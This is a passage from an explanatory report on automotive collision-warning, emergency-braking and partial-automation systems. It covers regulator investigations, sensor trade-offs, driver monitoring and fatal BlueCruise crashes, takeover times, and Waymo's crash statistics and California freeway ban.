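| Honda Insight, Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 2 or 3 | Investigation upgraded, January 2025 |
| Daimler trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 13, plus 1 death report | Information request, April 2026 |
| Volkswagen Atlas (2019) | 101,066 | 187 | 1 | 4 | Investigation upgraded, December 2024 |
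| Tesla Model 3, Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed without action, June 2026 |

Every case except Tesla had about one to two reports per 1,000 vehicles. These figures are not true failure rates, because many drivers never report a problem and publicity encourages others to report one. Among the same five cases, the share of reports involving a crash ranges from about 0.5% for the Volkswagen Atlas to 7% for the Daimler trucks. The trucks' share may be higher because their drivers report only the more serious events, or because cars have more trouble avoiding a truck that brakes suddenly.

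Honda and Volkswagen both told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system's limits. But many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. A dealer would have trouble reproducing an error that depends on a particular combination of road, light and traffic. In July 2026, Honda acknowledged in its *Product Update* (2026) that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration in 2018–20 Accords and 2017–19 CR-Vs. The update does not include the newer cars in the investigation, which covered models up to 2022.

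The Tesla case concerned adaptive cruise control and the company's more advanced driving systems, not automatic emergency braking (AEB). NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Some of the unexpected braking in Tesla's data coincided with its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. The agency found no collisions and closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, though it noted that this did not rule out a defect.

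A brief slowdown shrinks the gap between cars only a little, which helps to explain the absence of crashes. If a car slows by 15 mph (6.7 metres per second) and the driver behind slows by the same amount 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by 1.5 × 6.7 = 10 metres. If the first car instead brakes to a stop from 30 metres per second (67 mph), the gap shrinks by 45 metres. At that speed, a driver following one second behind has a gap of 30 metres, which is enough for the brief slowdown but not for the full stop.

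False braking does not seem to cancel the benefit of AEB, since the PARTS mileage study found no increase in impacts from behind. But that average could hide a problem in one badly tuned vehicle model.

### Why fixing one error can worsen the other

A stopped car and a bridge both approach the ego vehicle at its own speed, so radar cannot tell them apart by Doppler shift. They differ in height, but conventional radar measures height poorly or not at all. Braking from 30 metres per second takes 56 metres, and at that distance the underside of a bridge five metres above the radar is only about five degrees higher than a stopped car. A system that ignores all stationary reflections to avoid braking for bridges will not brake for stopped cars either.

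Designers can make an exception for objects that the radar has previously tracked in motion, such as a car ahead that slows to a stop. This exception doesn't help when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a vehicle that was already stationary, because the radar has never recorded that vehicle moving.

Adding a camera makes both errors less common, but the designer still has to decide what happens when the sensors disagree. Suppose radar misses 1% of stopped cars and mistakes one harmless object in 1,000 for an obstacle. The camera misses 5% of stopped cars and makes the opposite mistake once in 10,000 objects. If their errors are independent, the results are:

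| Rule | Stopped cars missed | Harmless objects braked for |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor detects an obstacle | 0.05% | About 1 in 900 |
| Brake only if both detect one | 5.95% | 1 in 10 million |

The stricter rule misses over 100 times as many stopped cars. Better sensors can reduce both errors, so OnGuard's lower rate of false braking does not mean that it misses more hazards. However, NHTSA's comparison covers only complaints of false braking, which do not show how many hazards a system misses.

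### Rare scenes, new places and confident errors

Another weakness of learned software is that its accuracy depends on the examples in its training data. The Waymo dataset described earlier has 486,995 training scenes of about nine seconds each. If scenes were picked at random, a situation that occurs once in a million scenes would have a 61% chance of being absent from a set that size. Yet a million cars that each drive for an hour a day would encounter it about 400 times a day. Developers therefore search for rare events, as Nexar did for BADAS-2.0, but they can search only for situations that they or an earlier model can recognise.

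Situations that are rare in a model's training data can be common in another country. A model trained in the United States may have been given few examples of three-wheeled taxis and may have learned to expect oncoming traffic on the left. A new camera can cause errors even on a familiar road. If its lens makes everything look larger, a model that judges distance from apparent size will underestimate the distance to other cars. Engineers can correct for a known lens, but differences in colour, sharpness and night-time exposure are harder to describe with a formula. Several of these changes probably affected the pedestrian models that did much worse on an unfamiliar dataset.

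The model's confidence may not reveal the problem. A typical classifier scores each category and converts the scores into probabilities with the exponential formula used for attention weights. Suppose a person in reflective strips gets a score of 6 for "background", 2 for "pedestrian" and 1 each for "car" and "cyclist". The formula gives "background" a probability of 97%, so a small change to the warning threshold would not help this pedestrian. The probability reflects how far "background" outscores the other categories and does not measure whether the image resembles anything in the training data.

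### Accident anticipation with noisy video

In *Predict and Resist*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested how well their crash predictor works on degraded video. The model extracts features from the whole image and from each road user, then passes them through a denoiser, a network trained to remove random disturbances. It combines the results over time to estimate the probability of a crash. Another part of the model learns by trial and error when to raise an alert, with larger rewards for earlier correct decisions.

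Researchers added two kinds of artificial noise to dashcam clips. Gaussian noise looks like the grain in a photo taken in the dark, and impulse noise completely corrupts some of the pixels. The table gives average precision (AP) and mean warning time on the CCD and A3D datasets.

| Noise | CCD: AP | CCD: warning time | A3D: AP | A3D: warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 4.29 s | 95.7% | 4.60 s |
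| Moderate Gaussian (level 5) | 99.6% | 4.35 s | 95.2% | 3.98 s |
| Heavy Gaussian (level 20) | 91.6% | 3.05 s | 92.9% | 3.96 s |
| Impulse, 50% of pixels | 98.0% | 3.38 s | 91.6% | 3.79 s |

Liu and colleagues' results give little support to their claim that the denoiser makes the model resilient. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, removing the denoiser lowered AP on CCD from 91.6% to 91.0% and slightly lengthened the warning time, from 3.05 to 3.19 seconds. At the next-heaviest noise level, the model did marginally better on both measures without the denoiser.

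The datasets are a bigger problem. About 91% of the clips in A3D show accidents, so if the test clips have the same mix, random scores would have an AP of about 91%. The model's 91.6% with half the pixels corrupted would then be close to chance. In CCD, as described earlier, the crash videos are less sharp than the normal ones. Heavy noise would partly hide that difference, so AP may have dropped because the model lost this misleading clue, not because it became worse at recognizing danger.

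Artificial noise also differs from dirt or rain. Gaussian noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, so averaging 100 neighbouring pixels reduces it by a factor of ten. If a patch of mud covers all 100 pixels, averaging cannot recover the cyclist behind it. In one recording of a real rainy junction, the model raised false alarms, but fewer and shorter ones than a version that ignored earlier frames. In a recording of a sudden crash, neither version gave much advance warning. A better experiment would record the same drives with a clean and a dirty camera side by side.

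### Safety standards, self-checks and updates

Engineers use two international standards for these problems. ISO 26262 (functional safety) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. ISO 21448 (safety of the intended functionality) covers hazards from systems that work as designed. Ford's overloaded computer falls mainly under the first standard. The CR-V that drove into a dummy wearing reflective strips falls under the second, since nothing in the car was broken.

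Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where it could happen (up to 4) and how hard it would be for people to avoid it (up to 3). A total of 7 puts the hazard at level A. A total of 10 puts it at level D, which has the strictest requirements, including a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Needless hard braking on a motorway, for example, would be at level C if it scored 3, 4 and 2.

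The standard also expects engineers to trace each safety requirement to the part of the design that meets it. They can do this for a rule such as "brake if time to collision is below one second", but not for a neural network that recognises pedestrians, because no particular line of code does the recognising. An audit can show that the network runs on reliable hardware and that its developers followed a careful process, but not that it will recognise any given pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, a supplementary specification from 2024, gives guidance on AI in vehicles, including how to choose training data and argue that a model is safe enough.

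Under ISO 21448, engineers must find the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, and reduce the risk from them. They must also look for conditions that nobody has thought of. Statistics can give a rough idea of how much remains undiscovered. If a test fleet records 1,000 hazardous encounters and 50 of them are of types seen only once, about 5% of future hazardous encounters will be of types the fleet has never met. This estimate holds only if future roads resemble the test roads. A retrained network may also fail where the old version succeeded, so miles driven with the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

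Self-diagnosis works best for faults that leave a measurable trace, such as a disconnected sensor, a computer reset or a radar unit that has stopped receiving reflections. A network that labels a pedestrian as background with high confidence leaves no trace of the error. Comparing the camera with radar, or one network with another, can expose some of these errors. But two networks trained on the same images may make the same mistake, which comparing them would not reveal.

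Software updates can correct a known error after cars are sold, though not always quickly. After one year, General Motors had repaired 86% of the 55,755 vehicles it recalled for unexpected emergency braking, and after two years 93%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V133* (2026). Over-the-air updates can deliver repairs faster, but also new errors. To check for new errors, a carmaker could run the old and new software on the same recorded drives and count needless braking and missed hazards for each. Neither Hyundai's recall filing nor Honda's bulletin reports such a comparison.

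## What becomes of warnings when the car drives itself?

The warnings described so far are designed for a person who is driving. Under partial automation (Level 2), that person only supervises, so the car also has to warn them when they stop watching the road. In a Level 3 car, nobody has to watch the road until the car signals the driver to take over, and in a driverless car there is nobody to warn.

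### Watching the person who watches the car

People are poor at supervising a machine that nearly always works. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites several studies in which drivers used phones and other devices more, and looked away from the road for longer, when partial automation was on. (The NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates serious accidents. It can recommend changes but not order them.)

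Carmakers therefore add attention reminders, which respond to the driver's behaviour rather than to anything on the road. Older systems measure small forces on the steering wheel, which show that a hand is there but not where the driver is looking. Newer ones estimate gaze direction with a camera.

Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on certain mapped highways, has such a camera on the steering column. In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the alerts escalate as follows:

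1. After five seconds of looking away, the driver gets a visual alert. A chime accompanies it unless the driver is looking at the instrument display, in which case the chime follows three seconds later.
2. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and then an alert the driver can feel.
3. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

Looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds resets the five-second timer, so a driver could watch the road only about 4% of the time and never get an alert.

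Euro NCAP's standard for top ratings is stricter. The car must alert a driver who looks away for three seconds, or whose shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count. IIHS allows more time but expects a stronger response, with an alert through two senses within ten seconds and a third kind of alert or a slowdown before 20. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that one of the 14 systems tested in 2024 earned an acceptable overall rating and none earned a good one.

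Letting drivers share the steering may also keep them involved. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop steering, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* reports that, in a survey of 1,260 owners, those with shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off the wheel in stressful situations. But the survey relied on drivers' own answers, and people who choose different brands may also drive differently.

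### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

One night in February 2024, a Ford Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at 75 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. The car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the Honda. The Ford's driver had received attention alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Throughout the last five seconds, the monitoring system classed him as attentive, although he looked at the central screen three times, for 1.0 to 1.6 seconds each, and at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds at a time.

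The NTSB concludes that a system should add up such glances. That is sensible, but it might not have prevented this crash. A two-second look at the road in the three seconds after the second alert would have reset Euro NCAP's count too. Nobody knows whether the driver looked up then, because the car recorded his gaze for only the last five seconds.

Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia, killing the drivers of both. The Mach-E's driver had been drinking and was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone. The car's monitoring system recorded her gaze as "front windshield" for the last five seconds, but an image shows her holding what was probably a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another driver look at a phone in that position, the system recorded him as watching the road every time.

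Neither Ford braked. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, to avoid braking for signs and bridges. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) was on, but it requires high confidence from camera and radar together, and Ford told investigators it did not expect current systems to reach that confidence in such conditions. This is the trade-off between missed hazards and false braking described earlier. Ignoring stopped cars is easier to defend if an attentive driver can brake, but the monitoring system could not ensure that drivers were paying attention.

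The NTSB completed its investigation in March 2026. It attributed both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation and recommended that Ford improve the monitoring and prevent drivers from turning off AEB while BlueCruise is on. NHTSA, which can order recalls, had opened its own investigation in 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025.

Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise by autumn 2026, and that the latest version works while towing. The mileage alone doesn't show that the system is safe. American driving as a whole causes about 12 deaths per billion miles, but BlueCruise's hands-free mode works only on limited-access highways, which are safer than average. Nobody has a complete count of its crashes either. Ford, for example, learned of the San Antonio crash two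 weeks after it happened, from a post on an owners' forum.

Stopped vehicles are a problem for other systems too. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating comma.ai's partial-automation software, openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

### Does partial automation lower crash rates?

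Individual crashes cannot show whether partial automation makes driving safer on average. IIHS (2024) describes two studies of the same Nissan and BMW models, one using insurance claims and the other police reports.

The Highway Loss Data Institute found that Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering, brought no further reduction. BMWs with FCW and AEB had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding lane centering to the BMWs brought no statistically significant further reduction.

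The police data seemed more favourable at first. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with no crash avoidance features, while those with only FCW and AEB had 49% fewer. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then compared the results by road type. Drivers use partial automation mainly on motorways, so a real benefit should be largest there. The table, from *Convenience or safety system?*, compares Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist with Rogues that had only AEB (for rear-end crashes) or lane departure prevention (for lane departures).

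| Crash type | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane departure | 25% lower | 31% lower |

The apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist was larger where drivers would rarely have used it, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference. Headlights may be one reason, since Rogues with the system were more likely to have better ones, and the difference in lane departures on motorways was greatest in the dark.

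Neither study could determine whether the system was on at the time of a crash. The cars date from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. The results give no good reason to count partial automation as a safety feature, though they do not show that it causes crashes.

### How long does it take to resume driving?

A driver who gets a takeover request has to look up, understand the traffic, and act. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about three seconds on average to take over. They were slower when using a handheld device or looking at a screen, and faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, or when the request included a sound or vibration.

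Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave simulator drivers either five or seven seconds to take over from the automation before reaching an obstacle. Those with less time decided sooner but generally responded less well. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) set no deadline for their 26 simulator drivers, who typically took about 4.5 seconds to take over when they had been monitoring the car and six when they had been reading a magazine. The slowest took more than 20 seconds in both conditions.

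An average of three seconds is therefore a poor guide to how much warning a car should give. Many of the drivers in that average hurried because they had to, and a safe warning time has to allow for the slowest drivers. Drivers can also take control before they are ready to drive. In the experiment with smells described earlier, drivers who got only a sound took control in under four seconds on average, but half of those runs ended in a crash.

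### Level 3: who is driving after the request?

Level 3 cars are very rare (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Ford plans to offer its first "eyes-off" system in 2028 (Claims Journal, *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes*, 2026).

UN Regulation No. 157, the main international rule for these systems, requires the car to keep driving after it issues a takeover request and to try to avoid any collision that becomes imminent while it waits for a response. The driver is responsible for answering the request, but if they have not responded after ten seconds, the car may begin to slow to a stop with its hazard lights on.

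Legal liability is less clear-cut and depends on national law. German law lets the driver turn their attention away from the road, but requires them to resume driving promptly when the car prompts them to or when it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the driving. A court might therefore have to decide whether the problem should have been obvious to a driver who was allowed to be reading.

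A ten-second warning also requires a much longer forecast than a collision warning does. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, at which a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds. At the current limit of 130 km/h it covers 361 metres, farther than most car sensors can reliably identify an obstacle. Forecasts of other road users also get worse over longer periods. The constant-speed forecast of a braking car, which was 13.5 metres off after three seconds in the earlier example, would be 150 metres off after ten. Learned predictors do better, but the winning entry in Waymo's interaction challenge missed more than a third of cases when forecasting only eight seconds ahead. VLALERT's takeover test counted alerts in the last five seconds, half the ten seconds the regulation allows for.

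Takeover requests suit events that a Level 3 car can foresee from a map or a weather report, such as a motorway exit or heavy rain. When another vehicle suddenly cuts in, the car has to respond by itself, as a driverless one would.

### Driverless cars: prediction without a warning

In a driverless car (Level 4), the forecasts go to a planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. Many times a second, the planner compares possible manoeuvres by their predicted collision risk, delay and discomfort.

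A car that drives itself can act on weaker evidence than would justify an alarm. Suppose it approaches the junction from the earlier example at 15 metres per second, and the oncoming car may turn across its path. Slowing to 12 metres per second shortens its stopping distance from 14 metres to 9 and adds about 0.7 seconds to the next 40 metres. That is worthwhile even if the other driver will probably yield, whereas a driver warned at every such junction would soon turn the system off.

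### An attentive human as the benchmark

Engineers need to know how well a good driver would have handled the same conflict. Waymo built a model of such a driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict"). It measures response time from when another road user's behaviour begins to contradict what the driver would expect. The modelled driver responds later to a car that creeps out of a side road than to one that shoots out, because the creeping car contradicts those expectations more gradually.

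Techyes' *Waymo pitted its autonomous vehicles against a virtual superhuman driver* describes how Waymo tested its own software and NIEON, the virtual driver, in simulations of real fatal crashes. NIEON avoided 10 of the 16 crashes (62.5%), and Waymo's software avoided 12 (75%). The sample was small, and Waymo designed both the benchmark and the test.

The UN rule for Level 3 includes a simpler model, which takes about 1.15 seconds to perceive a risk and respond, then brakes at up to 7.6 metres per second squared. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second cuts in front of an automated car doing 25. The modelled driver closes 11.5 metres before braking and another 6.6 while braking. If the initial gap was more than about 18 metres, the driver would have avoided the crash, so the automated car should too. (The sum ignores the time that brakes take to reach full force.)

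Such models can also be used to judge near misses. If the modelled driver would have kept time to collision (TTC) above two seconds and the automated car let it fall to one, the car did worse even though nobody was hurt. But a model that covers only how drivers respond to conflicts does not account for drivers who avoid them by slowing down early.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo found that its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

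IIHS researchers independently reached a similar result with less data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, while people often do not report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Only 22% of incidents involving automated vehicles qualified or possibly qualified.

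In the table, a ratio of 0.32 means that Waymo's crash rate per mile was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
| Hit a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
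| Hit a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

The reduction was 81% for crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The overall result is unlikely to depend on how the team judged borderline incidents, because Waymo had 64 reportable crashes and would have had about 203 at the human rate.

The IIHS data are too sparse to show whether pedestrians and cyclists are safer. Older figures from Waymo cover more injury crashes and show 92% fewer with pedestrians and 85% fewer with cyclists. The smallest reduction, 44%, was in front-to-rear crashes, which made up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. In most of the front-to-rear crashes in the IIHS data, another driver hit the Waymo from behind, and better prediction can prevent only some of these crashes.

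### Is the comparison fair?

The average human driver is an easy standard to beat because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding. Teoh and colleagues point out that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a driverless car "safe". It shows that the car does better than people actually do, while NIEON is used to estimate how well an attentive person could do.

The cars and people also drove in different places. Waymo's San Francisco service stayed roughly within the city, but the human figures cover the wider urban area, including Oakland. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Without mileage for each type of road, nobody can say how much this affects the comparison. Results also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly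 higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles.

The injury figures are also biased because the car was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. This is a real benefit if the empty car replaces an occupied one, but not if it adds traffic.

The study recorded no fatal Waymo crashes, but this is weak evidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than human drivers'. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes per 50 million miles, so a driver with the same rate would have a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

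The results also cannot be extended to other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The Drive calls the limits of the data the study's real takeaway, which understates a large and consistent difference but fairly describes how little regulators know about Waymo's competitors.

### The freeway suspension

The IIHS study did not cover freeways, where Waymo's cars have since had problems. On 5 November 2026, three of its driverless cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing repeated incursions into construction zones, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

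Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market, but it still offers rides on city streets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second halt to the company's California freeway rides in 2026. The California ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). In November it issued two more recalls on the same day, one without a fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

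Waymo says the recent construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in any of the crash rates above. The low crash rate is compatible with the ban because a car can be very good at avoiding other vehicles and still fail to recognise a closed lane. Also, 50 million miles on city streets provide little evidence about how the car handles a freeway work zone.

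### Which lessons carry over?

Much of what researchers have learned about warnings covers how quickly people respond, which sounds they notice, and when they get annoyed. These findings do not help a driverless car avoid a crash. The crash reductions for FCW and AEB do not apply to driverless cars either, because they come from comparing human drivers with and without those systems.

The problem of rare events also applies to cars that drive themselves, and missed hazards matter more because there is no driver to catch them. If a warning system misses one hazard in 100 and the driver independently misses one in 100, together they miss one in 10,000. Without the driver, the system has to cut its misses by a factor of 100 to match that.

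False alarms also remain a problem, because a needless emergency stop endangers the drivers behind, who still need a second or more to react. But in the IIHS data, other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind no more often than they hit human-driven ones, and probably less often.

Traffic conflicts are still a useful early sign of trouble, but they miss some dangers. A robotaxi that enters an empty construction zone is not on a collision course with anyone, so its time to collision (TTC) is infinite until a worker steps into its path. Blocking an ambulance may not register as a conflict either. In July 2026, the Department of Transportation urged developers to stop their vehicles from interfering with police, fire trucks and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. To detect such failures, companies and regulators have to count them directly,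 for example as road closures entered or emergency vehicles delayed per million miles.
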